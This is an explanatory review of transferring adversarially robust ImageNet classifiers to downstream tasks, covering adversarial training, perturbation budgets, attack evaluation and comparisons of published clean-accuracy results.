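# Transfer of adversarially robust ImageNet backbones to downstream tasks

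## What does it mean to transfer an adversarially robust ImageNet model?

An adversarially robust ImageNet model is an image classifier trained to keep its answer when someone makes small changes to a picture that are designed to fool it. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and most researchers use a version with 1,000 classes. People usually want to classify other things, such as bird species, car models or textures. In transfer learning, they adapt a network that already extracts useful features from photographs, which takes much less data than training one from scratch. Transferring a robust model means starting from an adversarially trained network.

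Security researchers developed robust models to resist attacks. Interest widened when *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that these models are often also better starting points than standard models for ordinary tasks that involve no attacker.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Salman and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a pig, which the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 labels correctly. Adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice makes the network label the photograph "airliner". The pattern looks like noise, but the attacker computes it from the network's gradients, which show how to change each pixel value to increase the network's error.

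Ordinary training gives almost no protection against adversarial attacks. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) attacked a normally trained classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 95.01% on clean test images and 0.00% under a 20-step attack.

The usual remedy is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down as a min-max problem:

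$$\min_{\theta}\ \operatorname*{average}_{(x,\,y)}\ \Big[\ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\ \Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image, chosen from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of changes within a perturbation budget ε. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the most damaging change in $\mathcal{S}$, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. When ε is zero, the attacker can't change the image, so the formula reduces to ordinary training.

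Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. Each attack step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Take a budget of 4 brightness levels out of 255 and three steps of 8/3 levels each, which is the recipe Salman and colleagues used at that budget. Suppose one pixel value starts at 100. If its gradient is positive, the first step moves it to 102.67. A second positive gradient would take it to 105.33, but the limit is 104, so the projection puts it back there. If the gradient has turned negative by the third step, the value finishes at 101.33. Every other value in the image goes through the same procedure at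 the same time.

After the attack, the trainer completes the training step by feeding the altered images to the network with their original, correct labels, computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights this time, and updating the weights. The next batch requires a new attack because the network has changed and the old perturbations are out of date.

The update treats the worst perturbation as fixed, even though it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses, because the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the perturbation that maximizes it. Real networks don't meet the smoothness condition, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues still found that the loss on attacked images fell consistently during training.

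### How large is a perturbation budget?

A budget has to specify a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is straight-line distance. The PGD formula above is the ℓ∞ version. Under ℓ2, the attacker steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection scales down the whole perturbation if it exceeds the budget.

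An ℓ2 budget of 3 is closer in scale to an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 than it looks. ImageNet classifiers usually take images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. The square root of 150,528 is about 388, so an attacker who spreads an ℓ2 budget of 3 evenly moves each value by 3/388, or about 2/255. Image files normally store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this is a change of about two brightness levels. Shafahi and colleagues give the same rough equivalence.

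An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to four levels. Changing them all by the full amount gives an ℓ2 length of 388 × 4/255, or about 6.1, which is about twice the ℓ2 budget of 3. But an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the change in a few values. Changing nine values from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ2 length of exactly 3, so this attacker can turn three black pixels white, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, and robust accuracy under one norm cannot be converted into robust accuracy under the other.

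The term "robust model" covers a wide range of perturbation sizes. Salman and colleagues trained models at ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. The root-mean-square change is a little over three brightness levels at a budget of 5, a third of a level at 0.5, and less than a hundredth of a level at 0.01, which is far below the rounding in an ordinary image file. Models at the bottom of this range are called robust because they were trained adversarially, but they offer almost no protection against attacks.

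The meaning of an ℓ2 budget also depends on image resolution. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a budget of 0.5 at the original 32 × 32 size, spread evenly, changes each value by 2.3 levels, seven times as much as at 224 × 224. Transfer experiments often enlarge small images to ImageNet size, so an ℓ2 figure cannot be interpreted without knowing the image size at which the attack was applied.

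### What robustness costs

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Salman and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network widely used in this literature, that classified 75.80% of clean ImageNet test images correctly. Their robust versions scored 73.16% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, 62.83% at 3 and 56.13% at 5. The ℓ∞ version at 4/255 scored 63.86%, close to the ℓ2 model at 3.

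Better architectures and training recipes have since made robust models more accurate, but they still trail standard models on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet models, all tested at ℓ∞ 4/255, with published accuracies for standard models of the same architecture. The robust models' clean accuracy was 8.52 percentage points lower on average, and only one beat its standard counterpart, by 0.39 points. The most robust of the 30 scored 78.80% on clean images and 62.12% under attack. The standard figures come from other people's training runs, so some of the gap may reflect differences in recipe rather than adversarial training itself.

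Adversarial training also takes roughly K + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training when the attack has K steps, because each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues report 5,418 minutes for training with seven attack steps and 780 minutes for standard training. For ImageNet, they cite an early effort that used 128 high-end GPUs. Their own shortcut uses the same backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) revisited single-step attacks. Most adversarial training on ImageNet just uses fewer attack steps. For example, *Generalist++* (2025), a paper on softening the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, cut the attack from ten steps to three for its ImageNet runs.

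For transfer, though, the extra computation of adversarial training is needed only once. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* that anyone can download a robust model from a public repository, and that adapting it on ordinary images then takes the same amount of computation as adapting a standard one. This accounts for much of the subject's practical appeal.

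### Why the choice of attack changes the score

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. It is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the worst possible attack within that budget, because a better attack may find harmful changes that the stated one missed. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, with the same weights and budget (ℓ∞, 8/255).

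Running PGD for more steps does not fully fix this. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced PGD's failures partly to its fixed step size, which may not suit the model and can leave the attack stuck at a mediocre solution. They also traced them to the cross-entropy loss that PGD normally maximizes. When a network assigns the correct class a probability very near 1, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can cause this, making a fragile model appear robust without changing any of its answers. For one published CIFAR-10 defence, dividing the scores by a constant sharply reduced the measured robustness.

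Their replacement loss, the difference of logits ratio, removes the loophole:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{b-a}{s_1-s_3}$$

Here $a$ is the network's raw score for the correct class, $b$ is the highest score among the wrong classes, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the highest and third highest scores overall. Any constant multiplying all the scores cancels from the numerator and denominator.

AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's test suite, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One of these climbs the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a variant of the new loss to push the image towards nine likely wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so it still works on models whose gradients are useless. An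 image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The user has no settings to tune.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of 49 published models, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded 10 points. The worst cases were mostly defences other than plain adversarial training. Robust accuracy fell from a reported 33.38% to 27.6% for a robust ImageNet model at ℓ∞ radius 4/255, and from 35.09% to 28.3% for one at ℓ2 radius 3. Current models still show a discrepancy, though a smaller one. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a robust ResNet-101 at 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack, both at ℓ∞ radius 4/255. For Swin-L, a much larger transformer, the two figures are 63.9% and 62.3%.

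PGD usually overestimates the robust accuracy of adversarially trained models by a few points, which is tolerable when methods differ widely but a problem when they differ by only two points. AutoAttack has become the default benchmark. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, follow a typical protocol by running AutoAttack on a fixed set of 5,000 ImageNet validation images, with budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 2 in ℓ2. However, *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that some single attacks now outperform AutoAttack.

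### Backbone, head and fine-tuning

An image classifier can be split into a backbone and a head. The backbone is every layer before the final one, and it turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The head is the final layer, which turns features into class scores. The ImageNet head is useless for a task with other classes, so people who reuse the model replace it with a new head, usually initialized with random weights. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) writes the new classifier as $f = c \circ h$, where $h$ is the pretrained backbone and $c$ is the new head.

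Transfer methods differ in how much of the pretrained network they change. Linear probing, which Salman and colleagues call fixed-feature transfer, trains only the head and leaves the backbone frozen. With a ResNet-50 and a 102-class flower dataset, that means fitting about 209,000 parameters while the backbone's roughly 23.5 million stay fixed. Their backbone was not completely frozen, because the running averages that the network uses to normalise its internal signals kept updating. Full fine-tuning, or full-network transfer, updates every weight, so the pretrained values serve only as a starting point.

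Partial fine-tuning falls between training only the head and retraining the whole network. Utrera and colleagues retrained zero, one, three or nine convolutional blocks along with the head. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) studies transformers, which offer more ways to make small changes. These include training only the backbone's bias terms, inserting small adapter modules between frozen layers, learning a compact correction to the attention weights (LoRA), and adding learnable extra inputs at every layer (visual prompt tuning). All of these methods also train the head.

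The choice of training images is separate. Standard fine-tuning uses unmodified images. Adversarial fine-tuning, called robust fine-tuning in some papers, solves the min-max problem again on the new task, but the outer minimization covers only the parameters that are free to change. The attack still runs through the entire network, so even adversarial linear probing, which trains only a tiny head, requires repeated passes through the full backbone.

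### Two questions that share a word

"Does it transfer?" can mean two things for a robust model. It can ask about clean accuracy: starting from a robust backbone instead of a standard one, does the adapted model classify more of the new task's ordinary images correctly? Or it can ask about robustness: after adaptation, does the model still withstand attacks on the new task's images? Salman and colleagues drew this line themselves, setting their own work on clean accuracy apart from earlier work on carrying robustness over. Good news on one question is no guarantee on the other, since fine-tuning on ordinary images can wear robustness away while clean accuracy climbs. (Security papers also speak of "transfer attacks", which an attacker computes on one network and uses against another. That is a different subject.)

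Two choices of pretraining and two of fine-tuning make four combinations:

| | Standard fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | The ordinary pipeline, and the baseline for clean accuracy. Little or no robust accuracy to be expected. | Any robustness has to come from adversarial training on the new task. |
| Robust model | Tests whether robust pretraining helps clean accuracy. Any robust accuracy is inherited robustness. | Inherited robustness and newly trained robustness, mixed together. |

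To measure the effect on clean accuracy, one compares the two models in the left-hand column on unmodified test images. To measure inherited robustness, one attacks the model in the bottom-left cell, which was never trained on attacked images from the new task. The bottom-right cell is harder to interpret, because high robust accuracy there could come mostly from either the pretraining or the fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues separate the two effects by adapting the same robust model with and without adversarial fine-tuning and attributing the difference in robust accuracy to the adversarial fine-tuning.

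## Do robust ImageNet models reach higher accuracy on new tasks?

Robust ImageNet models often reach higher clean accuracy on new tasks than standard ones. The advantage is largest when the new task has few labelled images or low-resolution ones, and it usually shrinks to less than a percentage point when researchers fine-tune the whole network on plenty of data. One early study found that robust models were less accurate. All accuracies below are for unmodified images, after standard fine-tuning on the new task unless stated otherwise.

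### ImageNet accuracy as a guide to transfer

Before 2020, robust models looked like poor candidates for transfer because they are less accurate on ImageNet. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) adapted each of 16 convolutional networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, to 12 other classification datasets. They converted every accuracy $p$ to log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%, and averaged over the datasets. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer accuracy was 0.99 for linear probing and 0.96 for full fine-tuning.

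But those networks had all been trained with the same recipe. When Kornblith and colleagues ran linear probes on public checkpoints trained with various recipes, the correlation dropped to 0.37 and was no longer statistically significant. They traced the problem to four training choices, including label smoothing and dropout, that changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point but made the features much worse for transfer. ImageNet accuracy therefore reliably predicted transfer accuracy only among networks trained the same way, and adversarial training changes the recipe far more than label smoothing does.

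### Results on twelve datasets

Salman and colleagues ran the comparison on 11 of the same datasets plus Caltech-256. They used ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and two versions of ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide. For each dataset they searched for the best architecture, training settings and, for robust models, ℓ2 budget. To keep lucky runs from inflating the results, they picked the budget with one set of random seeds and measured its accuracy with another. Each figure below is an average over ten trials, in percent.

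| Dataset | Linear probing: standard | Linear probing: robust | Full fine-tuning: standard | Full fine-tuning: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (aircraft models) | 38.52 | 44.24 | 86.19 | 86.26 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.40 | 50.75 | 75.90 | 76.41 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) | 81.29 | 95.50 | 97.72 | 98.70 |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs) | 60.08 | 81.16 | 86.20 | 89.22 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.01 | 92.54 | 94.85 | 95.67 |
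| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.87 | 85.16 | 86.54 | 87.92 |
| Cars (car models) | 44.54 | 51.35 | 91.37 | 91.37 |
| DTD (textures) | 70.32 | 70.38 | 76.11 | 77.05 |
| Flowers (flower species) | 91.83 | 92.05 | 97.13 | 96.94 |
| Food (dishes) | 65.73 | 69.32 | 88.61 | 89.10 |
| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 91.92 | 92.08 | 94.43 | 94.36 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02 | 58.80 | 63.90 | 64.97 |
| Average of all 12 | 68.46 | 73.61 | 86.58 | 87.33 |
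| Average without CIFAR | 68.02 | 70.67 | 85.50 | 86.01 |

Under linear probing, the robust models are on average 5.15 points more accurate than the standard models, but the two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of that gain. Without them the average gain is 2.65 points, and on DTD, Pets and Flowers the gain is close to zero. Under full fine-tuning, the average gain is 0.75 points, or 0.50 without CIFAR. There is no gain on Cars and almost none on Aircraft, and the standard models are very slightly ahead on Pets and Flowers.

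A small gain in accuracy can still matter when accuracy is already high. On CIFAR-10, starting full fine-tuning from a robust model cuts the error rate from 2.28% to 1.30%, or about two in five errors.

The lack of any gain on Cars and Aircraft is consistent with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that ImageNet pretraining can make almost no difference on these two datasets. Their best network reached 92.7% accuracy on Cars from random weights and 93.3% from pretrained ones. This is probably only part of the explanation, because pretraining raised their ResNet-50's accuracy by 3 points on Cars and 7 on Aircraft.

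### One odd network

Much of the linear-probing gain outside CIFAR comes from the widest architecture. Salman and colleagues also published results for every architecture and budget separately. Taking the best budget for each of the ten non-CIFAR datasets, the average gain over the standard version of the same network is 0.8 points for ResNet-18, 1.4 for ResNet-50, 0.6 for the double-width network and 3.8 for the quadruple-width one. (These figures flatter the robust models a little, since they take the best of nine budgets without a second set of seeds.)

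The widest network gets most of its gain at the smallest budget, ε = 0.01, where it is already 3.2 points ahead of its standard version on those ten datasets. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy rises from 79.81% to 89.90%, while its ImageNet accuracy barely changes, from 77.91% to 78.02%. At the same budget, the other three architectures change by between −1.1 and +0.5 points on the ten datasets. Because the budget is close to zero and only the widest network improves this much, a weak training run for its standard version seems a likelier cause than robustness.

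The CIFAR gains don't have this problem. They appear in all four architectures and grow fairly steadily with the budget ε. The ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 79.61% with standard pretraining to 89.31% at ε = 0.25 and 94.77% at ε = 3.

### Accuracy and robustness as separate influences

Salman and colleagues proposed an explanation for how a robust model can transfer better despite its lower ImageNet accuracy. In their account, accuracy and robustness each improve transfer when the other is held fixed, but adversarial training increases robustness while reducing accuracy. A robust model therefore transfers better than a standard one when the benefit of its added robustness exceeds the harm from its lower accuracy.

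They tested whether higher ImageNet accuracy still predicts better transfer among robust models by training six more architectures at a fixed budget of ε = 3 and fully fine-tuning them. ImageNet accuracy ranged from 41.03% for MNASNet, a small network, to 66.12% for DenseNet-161. CIFAR-10 accuracy rose with it, from 95.99% to 98.67%. A linear fit explained 97% of the variation, compared with 79% for standard versions of the same six networks. So models with higher ImageNet accuracy still tend to transfer better when they are all trained with the same robustness budget.

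Salman and colleagues stressed that the linear fit was tighter for robust models than for standard ones. This is true on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and slightly so on Caltech-256, but the fit was looser for robust models on Caltech-101, Cars, Flowers and Pets. Each line is fitted to only six networks, so one poor result can make the fit much worse, and the robust MNASNet reached only 26.98% accuracy on Flowers.

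The second half of the hypothesis is harder to test, because two models with the same ImageNet accuracy and different robustness usually have different architectures. The one close match in the results is between the robust ResNeXt-50, which scores 65.92% on ImageNet, and the standard MobileNet-v2, which scores 65.26%. After full fine-tuning, the robust network is ahead on six of the seven datasets, by 8.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.5 on Caltech-256. The hypothesis predicts this, but ResNeXt-50 is also a much bigger network. With the architecture held fixed, the standard ResNeXt-50 beats the robust one on every dataset except CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so at ε = 3 the loss of ImageNet accuracy usually outweighs the benefit of robustness.

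If Salman and colleagues are right, any technique that makes robust models more accurate on ImageNet should also make them transfer better.

### Do robust models benefit more from width?

Earlier research on standard networks had found that extra depth helps transfer and extra width hurts it. Salman and colleagues saw the same pattern in their standard models, but their robust models kept improving as width increased. With linear probing on CIFAR-100, the standard ResNet-50 scored 57.94% at normal width, 60.14% at double width and 57.68% at quadruple width. The robust versions at ε = 3 scored 79.43%, 80.61% and 81.08%. On Caltech-256, the robust versions rose from 75.42% to 77.48% to 79.24%, while the standard ones stayed between 82% and 83%. Salman and colleagues suggested that still wider networks might extend the robust models' advantage, though they would need more computation.

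The steady rise in accuracy with width is convincing for robust models. The contrast with standard models is less convincing because it depends on the same quadruple-width standard network, whose accuracy looks suspiciously low. The nearly identical network trained at ε = 0.01 scores 72.88% on CIFAR-100 and 85.07% on Caltech-256, well above the narrower networks trained at that ε. If it is a fair substitute for a standard network, width helps standard networks too.

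### Small datasets and short training

People use transfer learning mostly because they have little data, but most of the datasets above have thousands of training images. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera and colleagues varied the amount of training data. They took four ResNet-50 models pretrained on ImageNet: a standard one, one robust at ℓ2 budget 3, and two robust at ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. They fine-tuned each on six datasets at ten training-set sizes, retraining four different numbers of convolutional blocks and using about fifteen random seeds on average, for a total of 14,400 fine-tuned models.

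The target datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographed house numbers), MNIST (handwritten digits), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The table gives accuracy in percent after retraining three blocks and the head, with the standard model first and the ℓ2 robust model second.

| Dataset | 400 images | 3,200 images | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
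| CIFAR-10 | 66.84 / 71.65 | 83.77 / 87.56 | 95.36 / 95.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.57 / 21.74 | 51.46 / 56.91 | 78.49 / 79.24 |
| SVHN | 37.30 / 61.97 | 74.31 / 85.55 | 95.33 / 96.02 |
| KMNIST | 52.45 / 71.65 | 81.42 / 89.68 | 98.07 / 98.35 |
| MNIST | 88.09 / 94.28 | 96.40 / 98.13 | 99.19 / 99.42 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.80 / 82.09 | 87.97 / 89.43 | 94.51 / 94.72 |

The robust model beats the standard model by an average of 10.2 points with 400 training images, 5.3 points with 3,200, and 0.4 points with the full training set. The last figure comes from a single seed per dataset, so a difference that small means little. On SVHN, the robust model with 400 images is about as accurate as the standard model with 1,600 (62.14%).

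The robust model also learned faster. With 3,200 training images, it was more accurate on all six datasets after both 11 and 21 epochs (passes through the training data). This makes it the better choice when only a short training run is possible.

Utrera and colleagues found the biggest gains on SVHN and KMNIST, which they judged the least like ImageNet. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (Terzi, Achille and colleagues, 2020), from the same month, similarly reported that the advantage of adversarial training grows with the distance between the old task and the new one. Terzi and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of networks pretrained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. They described the result as a trade-off in which the network loses accuracy on its original task but gains features that are more useful for other tasks.

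Utrera and colleagues also pretrained one model with a single attack step instead of twenty and another with random Gaussian noise. The single-step model transferred almost as well as the twenty-step one. The noise-trained model also beat the standard model on all six datasets, though by a smaller margin than the adversarially trained models, so some of the benefit doesn't require adversarial images.

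The small-data results may not generalize widely. Utrera and colleagues fine-tuned every model with the same initial learning rate of 0.1, and a lower rate might have improved the standard model's accuracy on tiny datasets. All six datasets also consist of images no bigger than 32 × 32 pixels, which they enlarged to ImageNet size. Salman and colleagues also saw their largest gains on enlarged images, and when they shrank their other datasets to CIFAR's resolution, they got curves similar to those for the enlarged images. The 24-point gain on house numbers is therefore weak evidence that robust models would help with, say, a few hundred high-resolution product photographs. Transfer may be the wrong approach when data is abundant, since a network trained from random weights beat all four pretrained models on the full SVHN, KMNIST and MNIST training sets.

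### A study that found the opposite

A year earlier, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, had found that a robust ResNet-50 backbone gave lower clean accuracy than a standard one. They mainly studied whether robustness carries over, and they retrained only the last layer on ordinary CIFAR images. The robust source gave 88.33% on CIFAR-10 against 90.49% for the standard source, and 68.88% against 72.84% on CIFAR-100. The gap was larger when the source was CIFAR-100 instead of ImageNet, with the robust source giving 72.05% on CIFAR-10 against 83.05% for the standard one.

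Salman and colleagues found their largest gains on these same datasets, with the same architecture and the same kind of transfer. Here are the linear-probing accuracies for ResNet-50 side by side, including those of Kornblith and colleagues, who tested only standard models.

| Study and robust budget | CIFAR-10: standard | CIFAR-10: robust | CIFAR-100: standard | CIFAR-100: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
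| Kornblith and colleagues | 91.8 | – | 76.0 | – |
| Shafahi and colleagues, ℓ∞ 5/255 | 90.49 | 88.33 | 72.84 | 68.88 |
| Salman and colleagues, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.16 | 93.35 | 55.57 | 77.17 |
| Salman and colleagues, ℓ2 3 | 79.61 | 94.77 | 57.94 | 79.43 |

Utrera and colleagues suggested that the norm explains the conflict, since Shafahi and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget and Utrera and colleagues got their best results with an ℓ2 budget. The norm makes some difference, but it can't be the main reason. Salman and colleagues gained 15 points on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ model at 4/255, almost the same budget that Shafahi and colleagues used when they found a loss. In Utrera and colleagues' own experiments with the full CIFAR-10 training set, the ℓ∞ model at 4/255 slightly beats the standard one, 95.60% to 95.36%. Only the model at 8/255 falls behind, at 94.58%.

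Salman and colleagues also searched for the best budget on each dataset, which Shafahi and colleagues did not, but this can't explain the conflict over CIFAR. There, the robust models beat the standard ResNet-50 by at least 12 points at every ℓ∞ budget that Salman and colleagues tried, from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The search matters a great deal elsewhere. With ε fixed at 3, the robust ResNet-50 is less accurate than the standard one on nine of the twelve datasets under linear probing, so anyone who downloads a single strongly robust model probably won't get the published gains.

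That leaves the probing protocol, and the baselines suggest that it explains most of the disagreement. On CIFAR-10, the two studies' ℓ∞ results differ by 17.4 points, from a gain of 15.2 to a loss of 2.2. The standard models account for 12.3 points of that difference and the robust models for the other 5.0. The robust models may differ partly in quality, because Shafahi and colleagues used a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training and their model reached 59.05% on ImageNet, compared with 63.86% for the model at 4/255. Model quality does not explain the difference between the standard models. Kornblith and colleagues got 91.8% from a standard ResNet-50, which is close to the 90.49% that Shafahi and colleagues got and 12 points above the result from Salman and colleagues.

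The gap also appears on datasets other than CIFAR. Kornblith and colleagues reached 58.5% on Aircraft and 59.5% on Cars with a linear probe on a standard ResNet-50. The best robust models of any architecture in Salman and colleagues' study reached 44.24% and 51.35%. On eight of the eleven datasets that the two studies share, the best robust model scores below the older standard baseline.

The two groups fitted their linear heads differently. Kornblith and colleagues used an optimizer suited to finding the exact best linear classifier, chose among 45 regularization strengths, and used whole images without random cropping. Salman and colleagues ran 150 epochs of stochastic gradient descent on randomly cropped images with one regularization strength and two learning rates, while the backbone's normalization averages kept changing. Random cropping alone is unlikely to explain the difference in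 results, since Kornblith and colleagues also tried data augmentation and their average accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR, the protocol of Salman and colleagues seems to have hurt the standard features more than the robust ones. The published numbers don't show whether a robust model would also improve under the protocol of Kornblith and colleagues.

Robust backbones probably still have some advantage on CIFAR. The robust ResNet-50 at ℓ2 budget 3 beats the strongest standard baseline in the table by about 3 points on each CIFAR dataset, though a comparison across two protocols is shaky. The results for full fine-tuning are more reliable because the standard ResNet-50 baselines of Kornblith and colleagues and Salman and colleagues agree to within 2.5 points on all eleven shared datasets. The 0.75-point average gain from full fine-tuning is therefore a better estimate of a robust backbone's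 benefit than the 5.15-point gain from linear probing, at least for someone with thousands of labelled images and the means to fine-tune the whole network.

### Medical images and recent uses

The two large 2020 comparisons tested transfer to everyday photographs, written characters and pictures of clothing. Neither included X-rays, microscope slides or satellite images, which differ from ImageNet in ways other than resolution.

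*Useful Nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) examined patterns that help a classifier but that people can't interpret and small adversarial changes easily disrupt. On five medical classification tasks, models that learned only from such patterns scored well above chance. Adversarially trained models, which rely little on these patterns, were less accurate on test images resembling the training data but markedly more accurate on images with controlled distortions. This evidence is indirect, since it concerns adversarial training for medical tasks rather than the choice between two ImageNet backbones. Still, it suggests that a robust backbone could be less accurate if the new task depends on such patterns, and more accurate if a hospital's scanner produces images unlike those in the training set.

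Robust ImageNet backbones are still used for other purposes. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large comparison of pretrained models, they took the top eight places for linear probing. But the new heads in that comparison were trained adversarially, so the ranking doesn't show which backbone gives the highest clean accuracy after ordinary training.

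## Which perturbation budget and norm transfer best?

The best perturbation budget for clean accuracy depends on the downstream images. For small images enlarged to ImageNet size, accuracy is highest with a strongly robust backbone, trained at an ℓ2 budget of about 3. For ordinary photographs, it is usually highest at a budget of 0.5 or below, where the backbone has little robustness. The choice between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ matters much less than the budget. For robust accuracy, a backbone pretrained at one budget gives much weaker protection against attacks with a larger budget.

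### Clean accuracy across budgets

Salman and colleagues report that the best ℓ2 budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, and that budgets about ten times smaller tended to work best on their other ten datasets. The table below gives clean accuracy (%) for linear probing on ResNet-50. Its last row averages the ten non-CIFAR datasets.

| Dataset | Standard (ε = 0) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 |
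|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61 | 85.35 | 91.10 | 92.86 | 94.77 | 94.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94 | 65.61 | 74.18 | 77.14 | 79.43 | 78.20 |
| Aircraft | 37.27 | 38.79 | 41.64 | 41.83 | 39.32 | 37.65 |
| Birdsnap | 48.35 | 49.19 | 47.48 | 45.38 | 37.10 | 30.95 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.21 | 82.10 | 81.21 | 79.72 | 75.42 | 71.07 |
| Pets | 90.92 | 91.05 | 89.57 | 87.84 | 82.54 | 76.69 |
| Average of ten | 67.18 | 67.58 | 67.16 | 65.98 | 61.64 | 58.12 |

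CIFAR-100 accuracy peaks at ε = 3 here and in the other three architectures. The published peak of ε = 1 matches full fine-tuning of the widest network, which scores 89.04% at ε = 1 and 88.83% at ε = 3, but that difference is too small to favor either budget.

For the other ten datasets, the average score has no sharp peak at any one budget. It stays within about 0.6 points of the standard model's from ε = 0.01 to 0.5, then falls. Within that flat range, scores at neighbouring budgets can differ by more than a real effect of robustness would explain. Cars, for example, scores 43.56% at ε = 0.03 and 46.74% at 0.05. The differences among tiny budgets are therefore probably mostly noise, but large budgets clearly hurt transfer, with a loss of 9.1 points at ε = 5.

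Full fine-tuning reduces that harm considerably. On the same ten datasets, the average falls 3.3 points, from 84.26% with the standard ResNet-50 to 80.95% at ε = 5. On Birdsnap the loss is 2.3 points, compared with 17.4 when the backbone is frozen. The choice of budget therefore matters most when the backbone is frozen.

### The granularity hypothesis

Salman and colleagues suggest that datasets differ in granularity, meaning how small the differences between classes are. They illustrate this with an imaginary dataset of two classes. Images in the first class are entirely black, and images in the second are the same except that one pixel value is δ instead of 0.

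Suppose two classes differ by a change of length δ = 0.2. A standard model can separate them because its training didn't teach it to ignore such a change. A robust model trained at ε = 0.5 has learned to ignore any change up to length 0.5, including the entire difference between the classes. If it has learned this perfectly, it gives both classes the same features, and no linear head can separate them. A model trained at ε = 0.05 doesn't have this problem, since the difference is four times its budget.

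Enlarging the images from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 turns each pixel into a block of roughly 7 × 7, so the difference of 0.2 now appears in 49 pixels. Its ℓ2 length becomes 0.2 × √49, or 1.4. This exceeds 0.5, so training at ε = 0.5 no longer teaches the model to ignore it. This would explain why models trained with large budgets still transfer well to CIFAR.

The example is idealized because adversarial training on ImageNet trains the model to keep its ImageNet class predictions stable, but the underlying features can still shift a little when the input is perturbed within the budget. Full fine-tuning can also make the backbone sensitive to small differences again, which fits the smaller losses above.

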